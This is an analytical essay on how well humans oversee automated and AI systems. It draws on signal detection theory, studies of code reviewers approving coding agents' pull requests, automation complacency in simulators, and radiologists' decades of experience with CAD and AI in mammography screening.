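Reviewers can be right to flag less often when faults are rare. Evans and colleagues point out that someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer should probably doubt it. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much more evidence a reviewer should require before flagging something as faults become rarer.

Let x be the reviewer's suspicion about a case, measured from the midpoint between the curves for sound and faulty cases. At x, the faulty curve is e^(d'x) times as high as the sound one. Before looking, the odds that a case is faulty are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. After looking, they are:

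p/(1 − p) × e^(d'x)

A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should flag the case when these odds exceed 1. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d'

The faulty curve has its centre at d'/2, so the share of it above the criterion is:

sensitivity = Φ(d'/2 − c)

Φ is the reverse of the function z. It takes a point on the standard bell curve and returns the area to its left. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, the results are:

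- **Half the cases faulty:** c = ln(1) ÷ 2 = 0, and sensitivity is Φ(1), or 84%.
- **10% faulty:** c = ln(9) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.10, and sensitivity is Φ(−0.10), or about 46%.
- **1% faulty:** c = ln(99) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.30, and sensitivity is Φ(−1.30), or about 10%.

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three situations and always makes the decision most likely to be correct. But when 100 of 10,000 cases are faulty, the reviewer catches only ten faults and wrongly flags about five sound cases. That makes about 95 errors, compared with 100 for someone who approved everything unread, so a reviewer who aims only to be right as often as possible adds little at this prevalence.

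Of course, a missed fault is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the best criterion becomes:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln(k)] ÷ d'

The table shows the sensitivity that results, again with a d' of 2.

| Share of cases faulty | Miss as bad as a false alarm | Miss 10 times as bad | Miss 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 67% | 95% | Over 99% |
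| 10% | 46% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% | 84% |

Higher sensitivity brings many more false alarms. In the same 10,000 cases, a reviewer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm catches 44 faults and wrongly flags about 160 sound cases. One who considers it 100 times as bad catches 84 faults but wrongly flags about 1,600 sound cases, or 19 for each fault caught. A software team might tolerate that many false alarms for code that controls a power station, but probably not for a website's colour scheme.

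People seem to adjust their criterion far less than they should according to the formula. If the relative harm of a miss stays the same, it cancels out when we compare two prevalences, so going from 50% to 1% should raise the criterion by ln(99) ÷ d', or about 2.6 for a d' of 1.79. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study moved by 0.44, about a sixth as far, although misses had no real consequences in the test, which complicates the comparison. A shift of 0.44 would lower the sensitivity of a reviewer with a d' of 2 from 84% to about 71%. That is a rough forecast from one small study, but it is more believable than the formula's 10%.

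### Wrong from the first day

Reviewers can miss more when errors are rare even if they aren't tired or complacent. Someone could take a test on Friday in which half the answers are wrong, then start a job on Monday in which few are. With the same ability to tell good answers from bad, they could be catching a smaller share of the faults by the end of the day. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a block with many targets wears off over a few dozen trials, which is about one working day for a reviewer who checks 40 cases a day.

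Expectations can affect how hard reviewers look even before they have experienced how common errors are. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, notes that people look harder if they have information suggesting there is something to find. People taking a test usually have such information. Miglioretti and colleagues told their radiologists that the test sets contained more cancers than normal screening, but not how many more. Depending on the set, 14% or 28% of the mammograms were cancer cases, compared with about 0.7% in the radiologists' own practice.

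The error can also go in the opposite direction, because people bring a threshold for flagging cases from their job into the test. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compared 24 medical professionals with 26 trained novices at spotting cancerous blood cells. The professionals were reluctant to flag cells from the start, possibly because they had trained or worked where such cells are rare. An AI laboratory that tests students and a company that tests its veteran reviewers could therefore measure different thresholds on the same cases.

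How common errors are may even change which oversight method looks best. Judges in the debate experiments knew that one of the two answers was wrong, but judges in deployment might not have that assurance. If one AI proposes an answer and another has to attack it, and the proposal is right 99% of the time, the judge will learn that the attacker is nearly always wrong. An experiment in which both answers are equally likely to be right can't show how that judge would treat the rare attack that is correct.

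### Does it matter whether reviewers learn the right answer?

Feedback can determine whether people become more or less likely to report a target when targets become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots in shades from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end for the first 200 trials, then only 10% did for the next 400. When people learned after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue once blue became rare. When they got no feedback, they called more of them blue. Their d', a measure of how well they could tell blue from purple, stayed about the same in both conditions.

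Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "blue" less readily. People without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", and compensate by widening their idea of blue. A reviewer with no feedback might similarly start to object to trivial things when real faults become rare. But studies don't find this reversal consistently. It was not statistically significant in Wolfe's experiment with images of skin lesions, and prevalence made little difference without feedback in the blood-cell study.

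Reviewers at work often hear more about their false alarms than about the errors they miss. If an engineer rejects a sound change, its author will probably explain why it was fine, but the engineer may learn of a missed fault late or never. Wolfe describes the same imbalance at airports, where staff open a suspicious bag on the spot but probably never hear about a weapon they let through. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, people who hear mostly about their false alarms should become reluctant to flag possible errors. In the experiments by Bowman's and Michael's teams, constant feedback on an adviser who was wrong about half the time would have tended to keep people alert to errors.

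### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets. According to Chen and Howe's description of the procedure, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these images, the experimenters inserted ten blocks of 40 in which half the images had a target and people learned whether they were right. The miss rate was then no higher for the rare targets than for the frequent ones.

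False alarms also rose, and d' stayed about the same, so people were flagging more readily but searching no better. Later studies of professionals were more encouraging. In a 2013 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found a larger share of the objects in that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, such bursts of frequent targets raised both d' and readiness to flag, in these screeners and in specialists who examine cervical cells.

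How long a burst works is disputed. In Chen and Howe's study, the effect lasted a few dozen trials, so a burst would help a reviewer for only a morning. Wolfe's 2022 experiment suggests that the effect can last longer. In it, 803 people made over 300,000 judgments of skin lesions, in blocks of 80 images in which either 20% or 50% showed cancer. After a block with frequent cancers and feedback, people flagged lesions more readily throughout the next block, as much in its second half as in its first. The delay between the blocks, which could last until another day, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Perhaps people remember a rule they learn from feedback, while the effect of exposure alone fades. But a reviewer with 40 cases a day would finish a block of 80 in two days, so even this result is little evidence of whether a burst would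 still help after a month.

Bursts are expensive if they have to continue. The 2007 procedure added 400 practice images to 1,000 ordinary ones, which is 40% more work.

### A second reader, and other remedies

Adding a second reader helps less than it would if the two readers missed faults independently. In that case, two readers who each missed 30% of faults would both miss only 9% of them. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's 2007 experiments, however, the two tended to miss the same targets, and the pair did no better than its better member. When faults are rare, both readers require stronger evidence before reporting one, so both miss the faults with weak evidence.

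Chen and Howe tested whether employers could make better use of the second reader's time. In one condition, two people examined every image, 4% of which contained a target, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The participants knew that the extra images had been added and why.

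They flagged more readily anyway. In the first of two experiments, where the target was a faint letter T, they also searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader condition. This is what the multiple-decision model predicts when targets are common. But in the second experiment, with blobs that resembled tumours, both hits and false alarms rose, and d' was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe therefore didn't recommend a clinical trial.

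According to the review, longer searching alone doesn't reduce misses in difficult tasks. Frequent decoys help only if they resemble the rare target. Frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. So planting obvious typos in code would be a poor way to keep engineers alert to security holes.

The easiest remedy is to change the question reviewers have to answer. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants had to pick out the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, and it needed no training. Code reviewers could similarly be required to name the most suspicious line in every change before approving it, even if nothing looks wrong. But searching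 for simple shapes is very different from reviewing code, and after a few hundred sound changes reviewers might start to name lines at random.

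## Do people check AI work less closely as the months pass?

As software reviewers gain experience with AI-written code, they approve more of it and comment on it less. They may have stopped looking carefully, or they may have noticed that the code has improved. The largest study didn't measure how many faults the reviewers let through, so we don't know whether their accuracy fell.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

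*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency (checking a reliable system less) makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

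The system's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability changed.

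In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias has much the same cause. People with an imperfect decision aid make errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the aid didn't point it out, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Both individuals and teams make these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevent them.

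Complacency may depend on having competing tasks, which most oversight experiments leave out. A debate judge in a laboratory only has to judge the debate, while an engineer reviews code between meetings and has their own code to write. A short test could therefore overestimate how well people check AI work even in their first week on the job. Experimenters could easily reduce this problem by giving participants a second task.

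The flight simulator experiment was too short to show how complacency changes over months. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, and each person took part for two hours. Complacency might level off after an afternoon, in which case a long laboratory session would measure its full extent, or it might keep growing for a year.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity that researchers would need to measure. Take a person who has had an AI's help on every case so far, and compare the outcome of their next case with what it would have been if they were getting help for the first time. The difference is the habituation effect. The total effect of the help is then:

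total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose reviewers get 70% of cases right without help, both now and six months from now. With the AI's help they get 80% right the first time, but 74% after six months of using it. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −6 and the total effect is +4. A short test mostly measures the immediate effect. The habituation effect can also be positive, if people gradually learn when to trust the AI.

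Few researchers have tried to measure whether people check AI work less closely as the months pass. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, and only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

### Seven months of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied people who review the work of coding agents on GitHub, a website where developers share code. An agent proposes a change to a project by submitting a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or comment without deciding. Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests over seven months in 2025. Together they had written 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each.

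| | Earlier | Later | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late half of each person's reviews |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth of experience |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth of experience |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth of experience |
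| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth of experience |
| Median hours from submission to review | 3.9 | 13.5 | Early and late half of each person's reviews |

(Yu and colleagues give 11.2% and 5.6% for the early and late halves as well. That is probably a slip, because their figures for the ten tenths average about 9% over the first five and 7% over the last five.)

About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in their late half, 28% approved less often, and 20% didn't change. The rise was clear only among people who reviewed GitHub Copilot's work, at 9.1 points. Approvals also rose by 3.8 points for the agent Devin and 1.8 for OpenAI's Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but these three changes could be due to chance.

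The rise in approvals is 6.7 points by one measure and 14.5 by the other, mainly because the smaller figure compares averages over halves of each person's record. If approvals climb steadily, the gap between the first and last reviews is much larger than the gap between those two averages. The approval rates for the first five tenths average 29.3%, and those for the last five average 36.7%. This 7.4-point gap is close to the 6.7 points that Yu and colleagues found by splitting each person's record in half.

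The 14.5-point figure may also partly reflect a change in who was reviewing. Yu and colleagues pooled everyone's reviews and ordered them by where they fell in each person's sequence, so a person's third review counts as early and their eightieth as late. With 400 reviewers, the first tenth contains roughly everybody's first three reviews. But someone with the median of 17 reviews would drop out around the middle of the scale, and the last tenth would contain only the later work of the most prolific reviewers. If those people were always more lenient, some of the 14.5 points comes from their larger share of the late reviews rather than from any change in how they reviewed. The 6.7-point rise is safer because it compares each person with themselves.

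Most of these reviews only commented, without approving or requesting changes. The share that only commented fell from about 61% in the first tenth, when 28% approved and 11% requested changes, to about 52% in the last tenth. Among the reviews that either approved or requested changes, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%.

### Approval is not accuracy

An approval rate combines how good the code is with how good the reviewer is:

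approval rate = (share sound × specificity) + (share faulty × (1 − sensitivity))

Suppose 40% of an AI agent's changes are bad, and a reviewer approves 50% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. If the agent improves and 25% of its changes are bad, the rate rises to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 40%, although the reviewer hasn't changed.

Changes in the reviewer could produce the same 40%:

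| | Changes that are bad | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Approval rate | Bad changes approved, per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 50% | 10% | 34% | 40 |
| The agent improves | 25% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25 |
| The reviewer misses more faults | 40% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 100 |
| The reviewer objects to less sound work | 40% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 40 |
| The reviewer flags everything less readily | 40% | 58% | 14% | 40% | 55 |

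Depending on the explanation, the number of bad changes that get through falls by more than a third, stays the same, or rises to two and a half times its earlier level. d' falls from about 1.3 to 0.7 for the reviewer who misses more faults, and rises to about 1.5 for the one who objects to sound work less often. In the last row, d' stays the same and only the criterion moves. Most of the change was also in the criterion when Norwegian radiologists read long batches of mammograms.

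If improvement in the agents explains the whole 6.7-point rise in approval, the share of bad changes must have fallen from about 50% to 33%, given the reviewer in this example. With a more discriminating reviewer, who approves 70% of good changes and 5% of bad ones, a fall from about 61% to 51% would be enough. Either drop could have happened in 2025, when developers updated all four of these agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved.

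### Do the comments show less checking?

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust mainly because the number of comments fell by 22%, and tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

But a comment is usually about a problem, so better code would also lead to fewer comments, even from engineers who read it carefully. To see how much, suppose that reviewers never comment when they approve and leave an average of 1.4 comments when they don't. In the first tenth, 72.1% of reviews didn't approve, which gives 0.721 × 1.4 ≈ 1.01 comments per review, the same as the real figure. In the last tenth, 57.6% didn't approve, which gives 0.576 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81, close to the real figure of 0.79. Reviewers do sometimes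 comment when they approve, so this is close to the most that the rise in approvals could explain. Still, the drop in comments is about what we would expect if reviewers kept the same habits and found less to object to.

Two details in the data suggest that reviewers weren't all slowly losing interest. Those whose approval rate stayed about level didn't comment any less over time. The comments that people did write were also almost as long as before, at about 17 words each compared with 18.

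None of this evidence shows that reviewers stayed careful, because someone who skims also finds less to object to, approves more and comments less. The number of comments is so closely tied to approvals that it adds little independent evidence of whether reviewers were careful or skimming.

Reading time would be better evidence. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the agent's hidden defect, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. GitHub doesn't record reading time, so Yu and colleagues could only measure the hours between a change's submission and its review, which include nights, weekends and time in the queue. They suggest that reviewers faced longer queues and spent less time reading, but their data support only the claim about longer queues.

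### Experience, calendar date and human-written code

Yu and colleagues conclude that approvals rose because reviewers gained experience. If the agents had been getting better, approvals should have risen with the date, however many reviews a person had done. To separate the two explanations, the researchers modelled each reviewer's approvals using both the date and the number of reviews so far, which was possible for 343 people. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with the date for only 46%, which is about what chance would produce.

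The effect of doing more reviews is hard to separate from the effect of time passing, because the review count of anyone who works at a steady pace rises in step with the date. Only reviewers whose pace changed can help tell the two effects apart, and a typical reviewer in the study had just 17 reviews.

Even if a study perfectly separated the effect of reviewers' experience from the effect of changes in the agent, it wouldn't prove that reviewers had become less careful. Teams learn to write better instructions for an agent and find out which jobs it does badly, so the code they get from it can improve even if the agent stays the same. This improvement would look like an effect of the reviewers' experience.

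The comparison with human-written code has a similar limit, because it can't establish whether reviewers became careless about AI work or the agents improved. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' work and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' work, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

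The two explanations don't account for the fall in approvals of human code. Perhaps developers gave more of the easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones. This would raise the approval rate for agents and lower it for people, even if nobody got better or worse at writing or reviewing code. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of agents' changes stayed the same, but that doesn't rule out a shift to easier jobs, because a change of 50 lines can be trivial or very difficult.

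The researchers also looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which they take as a sign that the reviewers had changed. They may be right, but approvals would also have risen for all three agents if all three had improved during those months.

The study gives good evidence that experienced reviewers approved more changes, but very little about whether they missed more faults. They could easily have approved more both because the code improved and because they checked it less closely. Because of the low-prevalence effect, better code could make reviewers less likely to catch the remaining faults. A higher miss rate wouldn't necessarily let more bad changes through. If the share of bad changes falls from 40% to 25%, a reviewer can miss 16% of them instead of 10% and still approve the same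 number of bad changes, 4% of the total.

### Can reviewers tell when an AI gets worse?

Justified trust depends on good evidence about the AI, and reviewers produce much of that evidence themselves. An engineer who approves a faulty change and never learns of the fault counts the change as a success. Suppose 40% of an agent's changes are faulty, and the share of these that the engineer catches drops from 90% to 60%. The engineer now finds 24 faulty changes in every 100 instead of 36, so the agent seems to make a third fewer faulty changes, which looks like a good reason to check even less.

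Reviewers also need to notice if a reliable system becomes unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

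Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. There were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means they rejected the AI's wrong advice slightly more than half the time. They would have done better without the AI. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly. But this group often switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the advice from the start.

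Schlicker and colleagues asked the 48 participants afterwards about their experience, and only six mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. People in the group that answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. The researchers suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI.

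The paper opens with a system that works well for months and then suddenly fails, but the participants had only ten recordings to get used to a good AI. Their trust probably came mostly from the 96% figure, so they relied on the AI too much without having used it for long. Months of good advice might make such trust harder to shake, but a physician who has used a system for months also knows how it normally performs and might notice the change sooner. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so some of the final drop may have come from that mismatch.

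An obvious failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six programming tasks, some with hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to undo the effect of a failure. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the experiment needs repeating.

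Participants in the same study also improved, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. One participant said afterwards that this had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Engineers rarely get such feedback at work, so this improvement is probably a poor predictor of how well they would review over the next six months.

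The study also gives a small reason to doubt that using agents makes people worse at checking their work. The share of defects participants fixed had no detectable relation to their experience with AI agents, but it rose with their skill in Python, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of experience. People who have stopped checking at work may also still check well in a laboratory where researchers are recording their eye movements.

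### Boredom and approval fatigue

People might also check less because the work is dull or seems pointless, whether or not they trust the AI. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors had to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's behaviour.

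The tutors found the work repetitive throughout. One compared it to a chore, and another eventually didn't want to read any more. In the first workshop, they complained most that they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. They mentioned the task less and less in weekly meetings with the teaching staff as the semester went on. Practice didn't help much, since only one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery in week nine than in week five.

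In week nine, Faas and colleagues changed the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments. They also gave the tutors new tools, such as a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones. Seven of the eight tutors then reported more mastery, and several said the filter helped them focus on the more interesting conversations. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

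Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so we can't say that boredom made them less accurate. The workload was also light: at five conversations a week, a tutor would read about 60 in a semester, which a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day would finish in a day and a half. If eight people found so little work tedious, full-time reviewers may have a harder time. A one-afternoon experiment would miss almost all of this tedium.

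In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most pessimistic case, arguing that overseeing AI wears away the abilities that good oversight needs. Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI weakens people's skills, a claim that medical records can test more directly. Finally, they warn that because developers train models on human feedback, careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that people failed to check.

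This position paper relies on other people's research on automation, biases and critical thinking, and doesn't report an experiment that follows overseers' accuracy over months. The argument seems strongest for requests that interrupt someone who is busy with something else, because the flight-simulator experiment found complacency under those conditions. The argument is weaker for an engineer who sets aside an hour to read finished code.

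Mitchell et al. and Yu et al. both recommend rotating reviewers. Whether this would help depends on why approvals rise. If reviewers have become careless, a newcomer will catch more errors. If they have learned what an agent does well, a newcomer will reject more sound work until they learn it too. Yu et al. also suggest "streak audits", in which a second person inspects some of the changes after one reviewer has approved many in a row. These would be useful in either case, because the second person could find out whether the approved code was good.

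## What happened when radiologists worked with AI for years?

Early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms looked very useful in short studies but brought little or no benefit in years of routine use. Newer AI has helped screening programmes find more cancers in studies lasting about 20 months each. But the large studies didn't measure whether radiologists got worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which can happen even while a programme finds more cancers.

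### What the early studies promised

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, radiologists were to finish their ordinary reading first, then check the marks for anything they had overlooked.

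Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, estimated how many more cancers radiologists would find this way. They started with 377 women who learned they had breast cancer 9 to 24 months after a mammogram that had seemed normal or benign. A review by other radiologists implied that 123 of those earlier mammograms had warranted more tests. The researchers estimated that CAD would have led radiologists to 80 of the 123, and calculated sensitivity as follows:

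Without CAD: 377 ÷ (377 + 123) = 75.4%

With CAD: (377 + 80) ÷ (377 + 123) = 91.4%

This calculation assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark and leaves out the false marks they would have to look at and dismiss.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms with and without CAD. All 120 had originally passed as normal, but 31 of the women developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 17% to 24%. The increase in recalls is less surprising given that CAD had put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free cases.

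CAD hardly changed how well these radiologists told cancers from normal cases, with a d' of about 0.5 both with and without it. Their criterion (c) fell from about 0.7 to 0.45 with CAD, so they flagged more cancers and more normal cases.

### What CAD did in routine use

Researchers later studied 429,345 screening mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time and used it for an average of 18 months. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and they did about 20% more biopsies. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

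A second American study covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, while clinics were still switching from film. It compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The 107 radiologists in the study who had worked both with and without CAD did worse with it.

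| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study, without CAD | 32.2% | 83.1% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reader study, with CAD | 42.1% | 76.1% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Seven facilities, before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Seven facilities, after CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 107 radiologists, without CAD | 89.6% | 89.6% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| 107 radiologists, with CAD | 83.3% | 90.7% | 2.29 | 0.18 |

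The reader study with 19 radiologists predicted the first years of routine use surprisingly well, in that d' stayed the same and radiologists flagged cases more readily in both. But it did not show how many false alarms CAD would cause in routine use for each extra cancer found. About a quarter of the study's cases had cancer, so CAD caused only two extra false alarms for each extra cancer. In the seven facilities, about one woman in 200 had cancer, and the researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

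Anyone could have seen this coming by adjusting for prevalence. In the reader study, CAD raised the false-alarm rate by 7.0 points and sensitivity by 9.8 points. A clinic has about 199 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so the same changes there would cause:

199 × 0.070 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 142 false alarms per extra cancer

That is close to the 157 in the clinics, though the match is partly luck because the clinical gain in sensitivity was so uncertain. The short test was still of some use here, but people who looked only at the gain in sensitivity drew the wrong conclusion from it.

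### Did radiologists get used to the marks?

Unfamiliarity with the software doesn't fully explain the problems in the seven facilities. The results were similar when the researchers left out the first three months of CAD use, and they found no significant trend over time. But the study included so few cancers that a gradual change in sensitivity would have been hard to detect.

A larger analysis found a much smaller rise in false alarms. According to a summary for clinicians in the New England Journal of Medicine, 25 of 90 centres used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity at those centres fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity didn't change. Perhaps radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, or the original seven facilities were unusual.

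The most worrying result comes from the 107 radiologists in the later study, who missed about 17% of cancers with CAD and 10% without it. CAD doesn't mark every cancer, and automation bias may have led radiologists to be reassured by an unmarked image.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result, as the researchers themselves urged. The radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, so the results without CAD are based on about 230 cancers. They also read mammograms with and without CAD at different facilities, for different patients. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the main results.

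CAD also did better in one large British trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers in a trial of 31,057 women. The single reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers and the pair caught 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. So CAD might be a reasonable substitute for a second reader even if it adds little to the first.

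### Planting wrong advice

The easiest way to learn whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes is to plant some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, covers a well-known 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that did this.

Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. Its suggestions for the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It suggested the wrong grade for 12 of the remaining 40.

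Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81% and 25%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These effects are very large for a single set of 50 images. But a radiologist can choose the wrong grade and still call the woman back for more tests, so the effects don't directly measure missed cancers. The supposed AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the radiologists' decisions didn't affect any patients.

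Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm. When the AI made this mistake, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But each experience group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

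In both studies, "experience" means experience of reading scans, which may teach radiologists to trust their own judgment. Years of working with a good AI may instead teach them to trust the AI. Even recent reader studies provide little evidence about this. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, only one of the 22 readers from England's screening programme had used AI before. The others prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases.

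### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the largest randomised test of AI in cancer screening so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI changed the work:

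1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms in each group.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks.
4. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

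Sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each reading session to decide whether to use AI, so the same people read both with and without it.

In a randomised trial with real patients, screening with AI found 338 cancers and ordinary screening found 262, with about the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. This is a much better result than CAD ever achieved in routine use.

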